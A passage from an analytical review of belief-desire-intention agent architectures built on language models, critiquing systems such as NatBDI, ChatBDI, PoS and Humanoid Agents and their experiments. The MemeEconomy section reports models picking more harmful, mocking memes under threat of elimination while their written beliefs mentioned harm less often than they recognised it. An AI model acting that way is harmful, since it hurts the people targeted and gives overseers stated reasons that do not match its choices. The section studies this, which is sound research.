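| Open-minded | Also drop the goal if the belief that motivated it disappears | Either of these, or the owner no longer wants the shop open |

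If an agent drops a goal because it has become impossible, the larger plan that needed it fails too. If the agent drops it because the motive has disappeared, Jason treats the goal as finished and continues with the larger plan. In both cases the programmer has named the relevant belief in advance, so a stream of worried emails, like those in the trading simulation, could not change the agent's goal unless it changed one of those beliefs.

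Similar rules can handle interruptions. In one of Hübner and colleagues' examples, a robot cleans a museum and has to keep its battery charged. When the charge falls below 20%, the robot adopts the goal of recharging and keeps it until the battery is full, so the battery works much like a need. Two further rules are meant to suspend cleaning during recharging and resume it afterwards. In the paper's code these are reversed, so Jason would consistently suspend cleaning when the battery was full and resume it when the battery ran low.

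Even with fixed termination conditions, a designer must still decide how often an agent should look for a better plan. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studies this question in a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear. The agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and its effectiveness is its score as a share of the points available. A bold agent finishes its current plan before considering another, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

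Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time on deliberation that rarely changed their plans. But bold agents did worse than cautious ones when the world changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that had vanished and missed new ones nearby. The best policy also depends on how long planning takes, since an agent that could plan instantly would lose nothing by reconsidering.

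Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions, but it usually can't know this beforehand. Rao and Georgeff's compromise assumes that the agent can detect significant changes immediately, so it needs to reconsider only after one occurs. Detecting such a change is easy when a hole disappears from a grid, but harder for a shopkeeper agent, because a programmer can't list every customer remark that might matter. A language model could judge which remarks are significant, but calling it for every remark would bring back much of the computation that commitment was supposed to save.

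### Matching plans by meaning

AgentSpeak matches symbols, so a plan that requires `short(beans)` won't run if the belief base contains `low_stock(beans)` instead. *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) presents NatBDI, a system that stores beliefs and plans as English sentences. It matches them by textual entailment, judging whether a person who read one sentence would conclude that another is true.

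A NatBDI plan gives its goal after the word IF, its context after CONSIDERING and its steps after THEN. For example, the plan for getting a metal pot applies if the agent is in the kitchen and sees a closed cupboard, and its steps are to open the cupboard and take the pot. The words PLAN TO mark a subgoal, so the plan for melting water can call the plan for getting the pot. NatBDI keeps these goals on a stack, as Jason does.

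After every action, the program splits the new description of the surroundings into sentences, which become the beliefs. RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, then compares each belief with each sentence in a plan's context. It might judge, for instance, that "this room is called the kitchen" entails "you are in the kitchen". The rule for choosing plans is:

plan applies = for every context sentence c, at least one belief b entails c

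The program treats an uncertain result as a no. Because the model receives only one belief at a time, it cannot combine two beliefs to establish a condition. If no plan applies or a plan fails, a fallback policy chooses actions one at a time, up to 50. Ichida and colleagues trained this policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that raise the score.

NatBDI was tested on two of the 30 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary-school science. In the harder task, the agent has to find a substance such as water or mercury, put it in a suitable container and melt it. The task has nine versions, which differ in substance and location.

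| Plans in the library | Average score in the melting task | Average number of fallback actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 44.4 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 22.2 |
| 13 | 0.67 | 16.7 |

We would expect the last row if the plans completed six of the nine versions and the fallback policy used all its actions without success in the other three. The other rows fit the same pattern, with the plans completing none, one, three and five versions. So the score seems to depend mainly on how many versions the hand-written plans covered. In some versions the stove is broken, and the library had no plan for finding another source of heat.

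In the easier task, putting a non-living object in a container, the score rose from 0.66 without plans to 0.98 with 30 plans. The starting score was high because the environment gives half the points for just picking up a suitable object.

Ichida and colleagues based their plans on the solutions that ScienceWorld's creators supply, so it isn't surprising that the agent beat a policy that had to learn by trial and error. They did not compare the agent with a prompted language model. A fair test of the BDI interpreter would be to give a prompt-only agent the same 13 plans as text and check whether it follows them equally well.

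The entailment model also made a large difference. With the same 13 plans, the agent scored 0.33 on melting with BERT (110 million parameters) and 0.23 with MiniLM (22 million). One wrong judgement can end an attempt before the agent reaches the later subgoals. Current language models are much larger and would probably make fewer of these errors, but the agent would still lack a plan for the broken stove.

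When NatBDI runs a hand-written plan, it guarantees that the steps run in order and that the agent returns to the larger task after each subgoal. It doesn't check the model's judgement that the plan's conditions hold, or the actions that the fallback policy chooses. It also has no long-term memory for beliefs, because each new description replaces all the old ones.

The experiments measured scores and numbers of actions, not how steadily the agent pursued its goal over time. With the full library, the agent averaged only 21 planned actions in the melting task, and no one interrupted it or suggested another goal. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a project proposal, suggests rebuilding NatBDI inside an existing framework such as Jason and testing it on more ScienceWorld tasks, but doesn't mention testing how it handles interruptions.

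### Translating between people and agents

A language model can also leave the plans alone and handle only the conversation. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!* (2025), present ChatBDI, which lets people talk in ordinary language to agents that programmers have already written in Jason. Such agents exchange messages that have a type and a content. A "tell" message gives the receiver a belief, an "achieve" message gives it a goal, and an "askOne" message requests an answer. If a user tells an agent about a €255 bid for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December, ChatBDI should produce a "tell" message with this content:

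```
bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)
```

To turn a user's sentence into a message for an agent, ChatBDI needs the terms that the agent uses. Jason agents can send each other plans, so ChatBDI sends every agent new plans for reporting its beliefs and the events it responds to, which leaves the agent's own plans unchanged. When a user types a sentence, the program converts the sentence and the agent's terms into numerical vectors and finds the closest term. If no term is close enough, the user sees a message saying that the agent did not understand. Otherwise, a language model identifies the type of message and fills in the details.

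Gatti and colleagues tested these steps on 229 sentences from ten domains, including banking, cooking and house building. They used several models small enough to run on a laptop and varied how randomly the models chose words.

| What the translation got right | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest term | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Type of message | 63.6% | over 90% |
| Exact content | 25.2% | 45% |
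| Both type and content | 17.5% | not reported |

Some content errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks, which ordinary software could correct, but others were harder to detect. Identifying every message type correctly would not solve the problem, because the exact content was right only a quarter of the time on average. Larger models might do considerably better, but Gatti and colleagues did not test them.

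After translation, the agent handles a person's message like one from another agent. Its plans and commitment rules stay the same, but it can apply those rules to a mistranslated message. Suppose a customer asks the shopkeeper whether the supplier has gone bankrupt, and ChatBDI turns the question into a "tell" message. The shopkeeper then believes the supplier is bankrupt and, if it is single-minded, abandons the restocking. Confusing questions with statements was a common error in the experiment. Jason records the source of each belief, so a programmer could require that news of a bankruptcy come from the supplier.

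ChatBDI has two safeguards, but neither would catch this mistake. The similarity threshold rejects only sentences that are far from the agent's vocabulary, and the agent reports a failure only when it can't process a message. The accuracy test covered only telling and asking, not "achieve" messages, so its figures don't show how often a mistranslation would give an agent the wrong goal.

ChatBDI also translates agents' messages and plans into English, so users can ask an agent how it handles a particular event. Gatti and colleagues demonstrated this with a household robot that fetches beer, but they didn't measure how accurate the explanations were. In another demonstration, a person joined an auction among software agents and won with a second bid. Neither demonstration included a measure of whether the agents kept to their goals over time.

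### Writing a missing plan

A conventional BDI agent can do only what its programmers have anticipated. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025), Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues let the agent request a plan from a language model when its library has none that applies. They built the system in JaKtA, another implementation of AgentSpeak. A programmer can also include a request for a new plan as a step in an existing one. Because a model may take many seconds to respond, Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so that the agent can continue with its others.

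The prompt explains what a BDI agent is and lists the agent's goals, beliefs and available actions, with a plain English description of each. The model must reply in a fixed format that ordinary software can read. It may invent new goals and beliefs but not new actions.

In the example that Ciatto and colleagues also used for their experiment, an agent on a grid has to reach home and has no plan for doing so. A good answer from the language model consists of three plans. If the agent is already at home, it does nothing. If home is in a neighbouring square, it moves there. Otherwise, it picks a random free direction, moves one square and sets itself the goal of reaching home again. Picking a random direction is a new goal that the model generated, so the agent queries the model for a plan for that too.

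Ciatto and colleagues ran the experiment five times with each of four models and compared the generated plans with three written by experts.

| Model | Runs in which the agent reached home | Plans per run | Reusable plans per run | Misused goals or beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
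| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |

A plan counted as reusable if it contained variables, which let it apply to any object and not just to home. Gemini's plans were all reusable and used the agent's goals and beliefs correctly, but they worked in only one of five runs. GPT-4.1 misused one goal per run on average but succeeded in all five. A judge model also rated GPT-4.1's plans as the most similar to the experts' plans, at 0.60 out of 1, with the others below 0.50. With only five runs per model, the difference between GPT-4.1 and Gemini is just large enough that chance would not easily explain it, and the other differences could well be noise. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

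The interpreter still controls when a plan runs, and the fixed format makes the reply readable. But only instructions in the prompt constrain the plans' content, and Ciatto and colleagues leave checking the plans at runtime to future work. The model therefore also influences how persistent the agent is, unlike in NatBDI and ChatBDI. In the grid example, the agent keeps looking for home only because the third plan ends by setting the same goal again. If the model left out that step, the agent would move one square and the interpreter would mark the goal as achieved. A programmer could prevent this by adding Hübner and colleagues' rules for blind commitment, which include a test for whether the agent has arrived.

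The experiment recorded whether the agent reached home, which was its only goal. A longer test could show whether stored plans make behaviour steadier, since the agent can reuse a good plan without calling the model again. It would also have to count repeated mistakes, because a bad plan stays in the library and can run again whenever its trigger and context match.

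## Language-model agents that store beliefs and intentions

Ciatto and colleagues' agent used a language model to generate a plan only when its own library had none. In some newer agents, the model fills every BDI role. It writes the beliefs, sets the goal, drafts the plan and carries it out, while a program stores the results and checks some of them.

An agent can record an intention without the record affecting what it does. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) summarise Bratman as holding that intentions directly cause actions. In software, a researcher can easily test whether a recorded intention does so by deleting or changing it, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

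Nowaczyk names three places where code can give a record this kind of control. An adoption filter determines whether a proposed goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval. An execution monitor checks whether circumstances still support the intention. A reconsideration policy sets how often the agent replans and which signals trigger replanning.

### Running to the Moon

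Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, describe an agent from the University of Utah that answers questions with web searches, calculations and local files. Their main example asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon at its closest approach, if he could keep up his record pace. The expected answer is 17. The agent works in seven phases:

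1. Perceive. The model extracts abstract beliefs about the type of problem ("task requires computing a ratio"), concrete beliefs with names and values, and a desire, which here is to calculate the running time.
2. Formalise. The model turns the desire into an intention with a finishing condition that code can check. In this case, the store must contain a belief named "final_answer".
3. Deliberate. The model searches the library for a plan that fits the intention and the beliefs. If it finds none, it writes one.
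4. Execute. The model carries out each step with its tools and adds the results to the beliefs, such as a pace of 20.9 km/h.
5. Verify. The program checks each step's own finishing condition and ignores the model's report of success. After a failed check, the agent returns to phase 3 and keeps the beliefs it has gathered.
6. Satisfy. Once all the steps have run, the program checks the finishing condition of the intention. If it doesn't hold, the agent goes back to phase 3, up to a set number of times.
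7. Review. After every three intentions, the model looks at how often each stored plan has succeeded or failed, and keeps, revises or removes it.

The plan for the Moon question has five steps. Two fetch the pace and the distance and can run at the same time. The other three divide the distance by the pace, round the result to the nearest thousand hours, and write the answer. The plan uses the general names "numerator" for the distance and "denominator" for the pace so that the agent can reuse it for similar questions, such as how many days a snail would take to cross the Sahara. NatBDI's plans had no such placeholders. But the step descriptions in the example still mention Kipchoge and the Moon, so the model would have to rewrite them for the snail question.

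In several phases, the prompt also explains how later phases will use the model's output. Because the prompt says that code will check the finishing condition, the model writes that "final_answer" must be known, which code can test, rather than that the task must be complete. Checking then takes little computation, but the explanation also steers the model towards the weakest kind of check. About 90% of the conditions require only that a belief with a certain name exists. The model translates the rest into the logic language Prolog or, if that fails, judges them directly.

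Checking that a named value exists doesn't show whether the value is right. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and concluded that the journey would take 0.00036 hours. The speed of light would satisfy a condition that "denominator" must be known, just as 20.9 km/h would. The condition would also fail if the model had stored the correct pace under another name, and Lawton and colleagues list such naming errors among the agent's common failures.

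The intention governs the agent to some extent, because code keeps returning the agent to the same goal until the condition holds or the cycles run out. But the program also stops if any step's output contains "FINAL ANSWER" and a value, so the model can end the run with a wrong answer. The agent has an execution monitor and a simple rule for replanning after a failed check, which are two of Nowaczyk's three controls. Lawton and colleagues still plan to build the third, an adoption filter, along with other parts.

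### The test on 53 questions

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 level-1 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning and the use of tools. People answer about 95% of level-1 questions correctly, and early GPT-4 agents with plugins answered about 30%. The Utah agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Run | Stored plans at the start | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
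| Single pass | 0 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |
| Single pass with a plan library | 52 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |
| Three attempts per question | 0 | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

The last row counts a question as correct if any of the three attempts succeeded. The agent answered six questions correctly in the first round, one more in the second and none in the third. After a wrong answer, a model revised the plan for the next round, so the agent benefited from knowing which answers were wrong, information that an agent in ordinary use often lacks. The first round started without stored plans, much like the plain single pass, yet it produced six correct answers while the single pass produced five. The second round's gain of one correct answer is no larger than this difference between two nearly identical runs.

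The library's 52 plans came from the three-attempt run on the same 53 questions, so it had a good chance to help. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the plans overlapped too little with the types of question, which is a strange explanation when the questions were the same. They also argue that the library improved the agent's reasoning even where the score didn't change. With a stored plan for the Moon question, the agent looked up the right pace and distance and got 16.95, which the benchmark marked as wrong because the expected answer was 17. This is clearly better than using the speed of light, but it is a single example. The weak check is also a problem here, because the example plan's rounding step passes whenever a belief called "rounded_result" exists, even if the model hasn't rounded the number.

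The most common cause of failure was a web search that returned wrong or irrelevant information. The agent also tended to search the web for data that was in a local file. Lawton and colleagues therefore say that the accuracy doesn't measure the value of BDI. They didn't run an agent without BDI, so even a high score with better tools could not have shown what BDI adds. A simple comparison would give Qwen3-8B the same tools and let it work through the questions in an ordinary loop. The team's three planned ablations would change the prompt style, the source of the plans and the size of the library, but all would keep the BDI loop.

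### From 90% per step to 4%

Lawton and colleagues justify the design with a calculation. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of getting through a 30-step task is

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

This assumes that each step has a 90% chance of success regardless of how earlier steps went, and that a single failure makes the whole task fail.

The share of tasks an agent completes depends heavily on whether its errors at different steps are independent. If an agent gets every step right on nine tasks out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth, perhaps because a website it needs is down, it averages 90% per step and completes 90% of its tasks. If the failed steps were instead spread out so that every task contained at least one, it would complete none. An average of 90% per step is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 90%. The self-conditioning described earlier, in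 which mistakes lead to more mistakes, doesn't determine the success rate either, because it lowers the chance of recovering after a first error but not the chance of avoiding one.

Checking changes the other assumption, because a failed step no longer has to ruin the task. Suppose a check catches a share c of the wrong results and never rejects a right one, and the agent gets one retry with the same 90% chance of success:

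reliability per step = 0.9 + 0.1 × c × 0.9

If the check catches every error, each step becomes 99% reliable and the agent completes 74% of 30-step tasks. If the check catches half the errors, the agent completes 18%, and if it catches none, the completion rate stays at 4%. The Utah agent's usual check catches almost no wrong facts. A retry may also repeat the mistake, since it uses the same model and search engine.

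The formula doesn't explain the agent's low score. With steps that are 90% reliable, it gives a five-step plan like the one for the Moon a 59% chance of success, but the agent answered fewer than 10% of the questions in a single pass. Unless most of its other plans were far longer, its steps must have been much less reliable than that. The main problem was probably the quality of each search, and keeping better track of intentions would do little to improve it.

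### Belief, desire and intention as headings

Other systems use belief, desire and intention only as headings in the model's output. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that post memes to online communities to earn points called karma. In each round, an agent reads about a real viral event and picks a meme and a community. Some of the memes are harmful, for example because they contain slurs or mock a disability. The prompt includes a warning that edgy or offensive posts have a 30% chance of removal, which reduces karma. The agent has a moderate karma target under low pressure and a much higher one under high pressure, when the program also sends a warning that the agent will be eliminated if its karma falls too low.

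The model gives its choice in a form. Under "belief" it describes the event, the audience and the memes. Under "desire" it states its priority, which can be earning karma, acting ethically or avoiding risk. Under "intention" it names the meme and the community and gives its reasons. The program posts the meme and logs the form for analysis. It doesn't reject a meme that conflicts with the stated priority, and an intention lasts only for the round. Sakib and colleagues reasonably describe the form as a diagnostic instrument.

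High pressure raised the share of harmful choices in all ten models, by 14.8 percentage points on average. Sakib and colleagues retested two of the models without the form to check whether it had caused the increase. The increase fell from 21.7 to 15.6 points for GPT-5.1 and barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash (18.7 and 18.8). The researchers conclude that the form modestly amplifies the effect in some models. But the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1 with the form runs from 8 to 35 points, so that model's drop could easily be due to chance. The form evidently didn't create the effect, and there is no sign that it reduced it.

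Sakib and colleagues also compared what the models wrote with what they chose. Under low pressure, GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk in its stated beliefs every time it picked a harmful meme. Under high pressure, it did so only 43% of the time, while its share of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%. The models still seem able to recognise harm. When they judged 92 of the memes outside the market, they called 81 harmful, but they acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes when choosing under pressure.

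In another experiment, when three models advised a client instead of posting for themselves, the share of their harmful choices in which they mentioned harm rose by 12.6 percentage points, but they also chose harmful memes 9.1 points more often. If the written beliefs governed the choice, more concern about harm should have led to fewer harmful memes.

The stated desires were no better a guide. Under high pressure, the models gave karma as their priority from the first round, but harmful memes were a poor way to earn it. For a meme with base score b, posted to the right community, the expected karma was:

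harmful meme: 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

funny meme: 6b

Harmful memes had somewhat higher base scores, but the best funny meme had higher expected karma in all 98 events. The agents knew the risk of removal but not the exact payoffs, so they may have misjudged the expected karma. A program given the payoffs and enforcing the stated priority would have blocked the harmful posts.

The measure of acknowledged harm is crude. It searches each belief for any of 30 words or phrases, including "dark" and "ban", and counts matches inside other words, so "husband" counts because it contains "ban". The measure agreed only moderately with the majority verdict of three model judges (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The form also has a field for whether the model acknowledges the risk. Acknowledgment in that field rose under pressure, while the keyword measure fell.

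A log like this could govern actions if another program read it and blocked bad choices. GPT-5.1 caught only a third of the harmful choices in that role. Sakib and colleagues then trained a small model on the logs, and it correctly passed or blocked choices 97.5% of the time. However, its input included the label that marks a meme as harmful, which determines the right decision, so the result is little evidence of how useful the stated beliefs and desires are.

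Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, store some of their agents' state outside the language model. In their main experiment, 20 agents play elderly members of a community for 25 rounds. Some agents propose joint projects, which their neighbours accept or refuse. Each agent that accepts then decides privately whether to keep its promise. The program stores each agent's trust in others and its sense of reciprocity as numbers out of five, and lowers trust when an agent breaks a promise. Belief, desire and intention appear only as questions in the prompt, such as whether the partner will also keep its word.

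Accepting a project is the closest thing here to an intention in Bratman's sense. The program stores the acceptance and includes it in a later prompt. But that prompt also lists what the agent would gain by backing out and has the model choose again between "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT", so the earlier decision is only one consideration among several.

Removing the BDI module cut the cooperation rate by 71.6% and left average trust in the community at 1.39 instead of 3.47. Ling and colleagues conclude that BDI is the core of the agents' decision-making. However, their formal description of the module includes the language model's choice of action, so the ablation may have removed much more than three headings. They don't explain how the agents made decisions without the module. Trust fell from a starting value of 2.46, so whatever replaced the module probably made agents break most of their promises.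 A more informative ablation would keep the model, the trust scores and the history, and delete only the headings. Sakib and colleagues did something close to this and found little difference.

### Comparisons on long tasks

The best evidence for storing beliefs and goals comes from Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*. Their system, PoS, stores a description of the current situation, the goal, and a list of what the agent still has to find out or achieve. It selects one of these requirements as the current focus, which works much like an intention. Luo and colleagues compared it with an agent that received the full history of its actions and observations. They used three recent models and four benchmarks: household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), tasks with very long descriptions of the environment (LOCA-Bench), the diagnosis of software failures (RCA-100) and the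 diagnosis of patients (ClinDiag). These are the success rates for Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Version | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| PoS without consistency check | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| PoS without recovery from loops | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

PoS also beat the full history on every benchmark with the other two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3. The gains were smaller where scores with the full history were already high. For example, GLM-5.3 completed 93% of the household tasks with the full history and 97% with PoS.

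The consistency check looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for beliefs that conflict with what the agent has observed. A separate call to the same model does the checking, and the acting model then decides what to revise. Most of PoS's improvement on LOCA-Bench came from this check. Without it, PoS still stored beliefs and requirements but did only about as well as the full history with Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.3, and two points worse with Kimi-K3.

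The recovery step deals with loops like those in Vending-Bench. Over a window of recent steps, the program calculates:

health = 1 − persistence × (the larger of stagnation and recurrence)

Persistence is the share of open requirements that have stayed open throughout, stagnation is the share of steps without progress, and recurrence is how often the relevant part of the situation repeats. If every requirement is still open and eight of the last ten steps made no progress, health is at most 0.2. The program calculates health separately for things to find out and things to achieve, and uses the worse result. When health gets too low, the program adds instructions to the prompt, such as to stop repeating an action or to look for evidence that would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

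During recovery, the agent keeps the current requirement and reconsiders how to meet it. These targeted instructions worked better on all four benchmarks than a general prompt to recover. But they are still only text, so the model can fail to follow them. Luo and colleagues didn't test PoS without the current requirement, so their results are better evidence for PoS as a whole than for the stored intention in particular. On RCA-100, PoS used five times as many tokens as an agent given the full history, and some of the improvement may come from that extra computation.

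Other ways of organising the history often did not help. HiAgent, which arranges an agent's memory around subgoals, scored 17 to 20 points lower on LOCA-Bench than using the full history. LongHorizon-Harness, which keeps an audited record of requirements and results, gained nine points on the same benchmark with Qwen3.7-Plus but lost two with Kimi-K3. In ClinDiag with GLM-5.3, none of the four existing methods that Luo and colleagues tried beat using the full history.

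*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether a stored intention governs action. The agent plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model can only make proposals, and code controls what the agent believes and plans. A proposed rule about the game counts as tested only if the agent logged a prediction before acting and the prediction came true.

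Arjmandi switched off the store of committed plans and left the rest of the system running. The program still worked out the plan that the full system would have followed, but hid it from the model and measured how often the agent departed from it. This abandonment rate was 0 with the store on. Switching the store off raised it to 1 in two runs, and the program could not calculate it for a third, which never got far enough to have a plan.

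The stored plan clearly governed what the agent did. But "goal abandonment" is a misleading name for the difference, because the agent without the store couldn't see the plan it was said to abandon. Following the plan didn't help the agent win. Neither the full system nor any of the versions it was compared with completed a level in 52 runs. In a typical run of 400 actions, the agent tested about three theories of how the game worked, all of them wrong.

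A smaller comparison, in *AgenticSTS* (2026), was inconclusive. An agent playing Slay the Spire 2, a card game that takes hundreds of decisions, won six of ten games when it could retrieve stored strategic skills and three of ten without a store. With so few games, a gap this large would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.37). The skills are also advice on how to play rather than intentions, so even a real effect wouldn't show that storing intentions helps.

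Interactive stories might be a better test of commitment. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate stories based on 100 film plots while an adversarial player tried to skip ahead or force contradictions. Each story had conditions that must stay true, events that must happen in a certain order, and goals it must reach. Another model compared every reply with these commitments and the established facts, and ended the run at the first confirmed conflict. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in only 42% of its runs, and very few runs of any model reached all the goals within 100 turns. A module that sent each conflict back to the narrator before the player saw the reply, instead of ending the run, could improve these results substantially.

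Two other benchmarks measure commitment more directly. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can remember an intention while doing other things and act on it only at the right time or cue, which the missing guests at Isabella's party failed to do. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) uses side questions, rather than task completion, to test whether an agent has kept track of its commitments. A test should measure both commitment and task completion, because Arjmandi's agent followed its plans perfectly but never finished a level.

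## Needs as numbers that fall and are refilled

A need returns after it is met, unlike an intention, which an agent can complete. A shopkeeper who eats at noon, for example, will be hungry again by evening. A needs module therefore runs in a continuous loop. The program stores a level for each need and lowers it as simulated time passes. It adds a description of the level, such as "slightly hungry", to the prompt, and the model proposes an action. The model then assesses how the action affected each need, and the program stores the new levels.

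In *Humanoid Agents*, Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023) added this loop to Smallville's planner and ran it on GPT-3.5, as Park and colleagues had. They argued that people rarely follow a whole day's plan exactly. A character who is tired at three in the afternoon should be able to nap, even if the plan puts bedtime at midnight.

### A morning at the pharmacy

Each character in Humanoid Agents has a level from 0 to 10 for fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy. Energy starts the day at 10 and the others at 5. Every 15 minutes, the character does one activity from its plan, and the program asks the model a yes-or-no question about each need, such as whether the activity involves eating food. If the answer is yes, the level rises by one; if it is no, the level has a fixed chance of dropping by one. Over five hours, fullness and health lose an average of one point each, social contact and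 fun lose four each, and energy loses five.

When a level falls to 3, the program starts describing it in the prompt. A social level of 3 becomes "slightly lonely", 2 is "lonely", 1 is "very lonely" and 0 is "extremely lonely". The prompt also includes the rest of the day's plan, and the model decides whether to change it. If so, the model describes the change in one sentence and then writes a new plan.

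Suppose John Lin, Smallville's pharmacist, has breakfast alone and plans to spend the rest of the morning counting stock by himself. If his levels fall at exactly the average rates, the morning goes like this:

| Time | What John has just done | Fullness | Social contact | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | Woken up | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6:30 | Eaten breakfast for two quarter-hours | 7 | 5 | 10 |
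| 8:30 | Counted stock alone | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| 9:00 | Phoned his son Eddy for two quarter-hours | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 11:30 | Counted stock alone | 6 | 3 | 5 |

At 8:30 the prompt describes John as slightly lonely, and the model adds the phone call to his plan. At 11:30 he is slightly lonely again, so the model may suggest lunch with a neighbour. In between, he goes back to stocktaking only because the model kept it in the new plan. The program has no separate record of the unfinished job.

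Hunger plays no part in this morning. Even without breakfast, John's fullness wouldn't reach 3 until about four in the afternoon.

The module may have little effect on an ordinary day. Wang, Chiu and Chiu report that characters spend an average of 2.75 hours of their 18-hour day eating. Each quarter-hour of eating adds one point to fullness, so they gain 11 points and lose about three over the rest of the day. They also gain about 35 points of social contact and lose about seven. Because the scale ends at 10, these levels would be near the top for much of the day, and a need would become urgent mainly when the plan neglected it for hours, as John's does. The researchers say they chose the rates of decline so that needs would influence behaviour, but these averages suggest that most needs refill much faster than they fall.

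### Starting the day with a need at zero

Wang, Chiu and Chiu tested whether the levels affect what characters do by setting one need to zero at the start of a day. They measured how much time each character then spent satisfying that need and compared this with a normal day. They did this for eight characters: John, Eddy, and six from the sitcoms *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*.

| Need set to zero | Average change in time spent on it | Lowest and highest change |
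|---|---|---|
| Health | +156% | +53% to +240% |
| Energy | +56% | −39% to +153% |
| Fullness | +35% | −45% to +112% |
| Social contact | +12% | −15% to +34% |
| Fun | −9% | −26% to +12% |

With eight characters and a single day each, only the increases for health and energy are clearly larger than chance would explain. Rachel from *Friends* spent 45% less time eating on the day she woke up extremely hungry, and two other characters didn't change their eating at all.

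Wang, Chiu and Chiu note that the needs with the largest effects are those Maslow placed lowest in the hierarchy. But the effects are percentages, so they look larger for needs that characters normally spend little time on. An extra hour is a 36% increase for health, which normally takes 2.75 hours a day, but only 9% for fun, which takes 11. The researchers point out that characters already spend so much time on fun and socialising that a shortage disappears early in the day.

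The increase for health was also much larger than the module required. One hour of healthy activity raises the level from 0 to 4, and the program then leaves health out of its prompts, but the increase was more than four hours (156% of 2.75 hours). The model probably rewrote the rest of the day around being ill. The program prompts for a new plan when a need is low but not when it has recovered, so a character can go on resting and seeing doctors long after its health is back to normal.

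Changing a stored value and watching the behaviour is a good way to test whether the value matters, and health evidently did. The test doesn't show that the value had to be a number in a program, because a prompt-only character described as having woken up extremely unwell might have changed its day just as much. Unlike a prompt alone, the program removes the description once the level rises, but the test didn't measure whether characters then returned to what they had been doing.

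### Company from the stockroom

The loop depends on the model's yes-or-no answers. Three volunteers answered the same questions about 144 activities, which made up one day for John and Eddy, and Wang, Chiu and Chiu took the majority answer for each. The model did well on fullness and energy, matching the volunteers on 97% and 86% of activities. It was much too generous with the other three needs:

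| Need | Activities the model credited | Activities people credited | Credited by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 49 (34%) | 7 (4.9%) | 6 |
| Fun | 64 (44.4%) | 15 (10.4%) | 15 |
| Social contact | 68 (47.2%) | 35 (24.3%) | 33 |

(The last column follows from the accuracy the paper gives for each need.) The model rarely missed an activity that people judged to meet a need, but 43 of the 49 activities it counted as good for a character's health were not. Many of those 43 involved John handling other people's medicine at the pharmacy. The model also counted routine parts of a character's job as fun, which is more debatable because John is described as someone who loves to help people.

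It also counted activities that didn't mention anybody else, such as checking the inventory, as social contact. With that error, the module would still run as designed, but John's social level would not reflect his day. The level would rise by one every quarter of an hour while he checked stock alone, reaching 10 by a quarter to eight, so he would never become lonely and the phone call would never happen.

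The same answers probably supplied the measurements in the zero-level test. Its average of 11 hours of fun is hard to explain otherwise, since the volunteers found only about a tenth of John and Eddy's activities enjoyable. So health, the need with the largest effect, is also the one the model judged least reliably relative to how often it occurred. Current models would surely make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5, but a designer would still have to check their answers against human labels, as Wang, Chiu and Chiu did.

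### D2A's eleven desires

In Humanoid Agents, needs interrupt a plan. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2025) describes D2A, an agent that has no plan and chooses every activity based on its needs. D2A controls a character named Alice in a text-based house with four rooms. Her only standing goal is to live comfortably. She has eleven "desires", including hunger, social connectivity, joy, passion and spiritual satisfaction, each with a level from 0 (least satisfied) to 10 (most satisfied).

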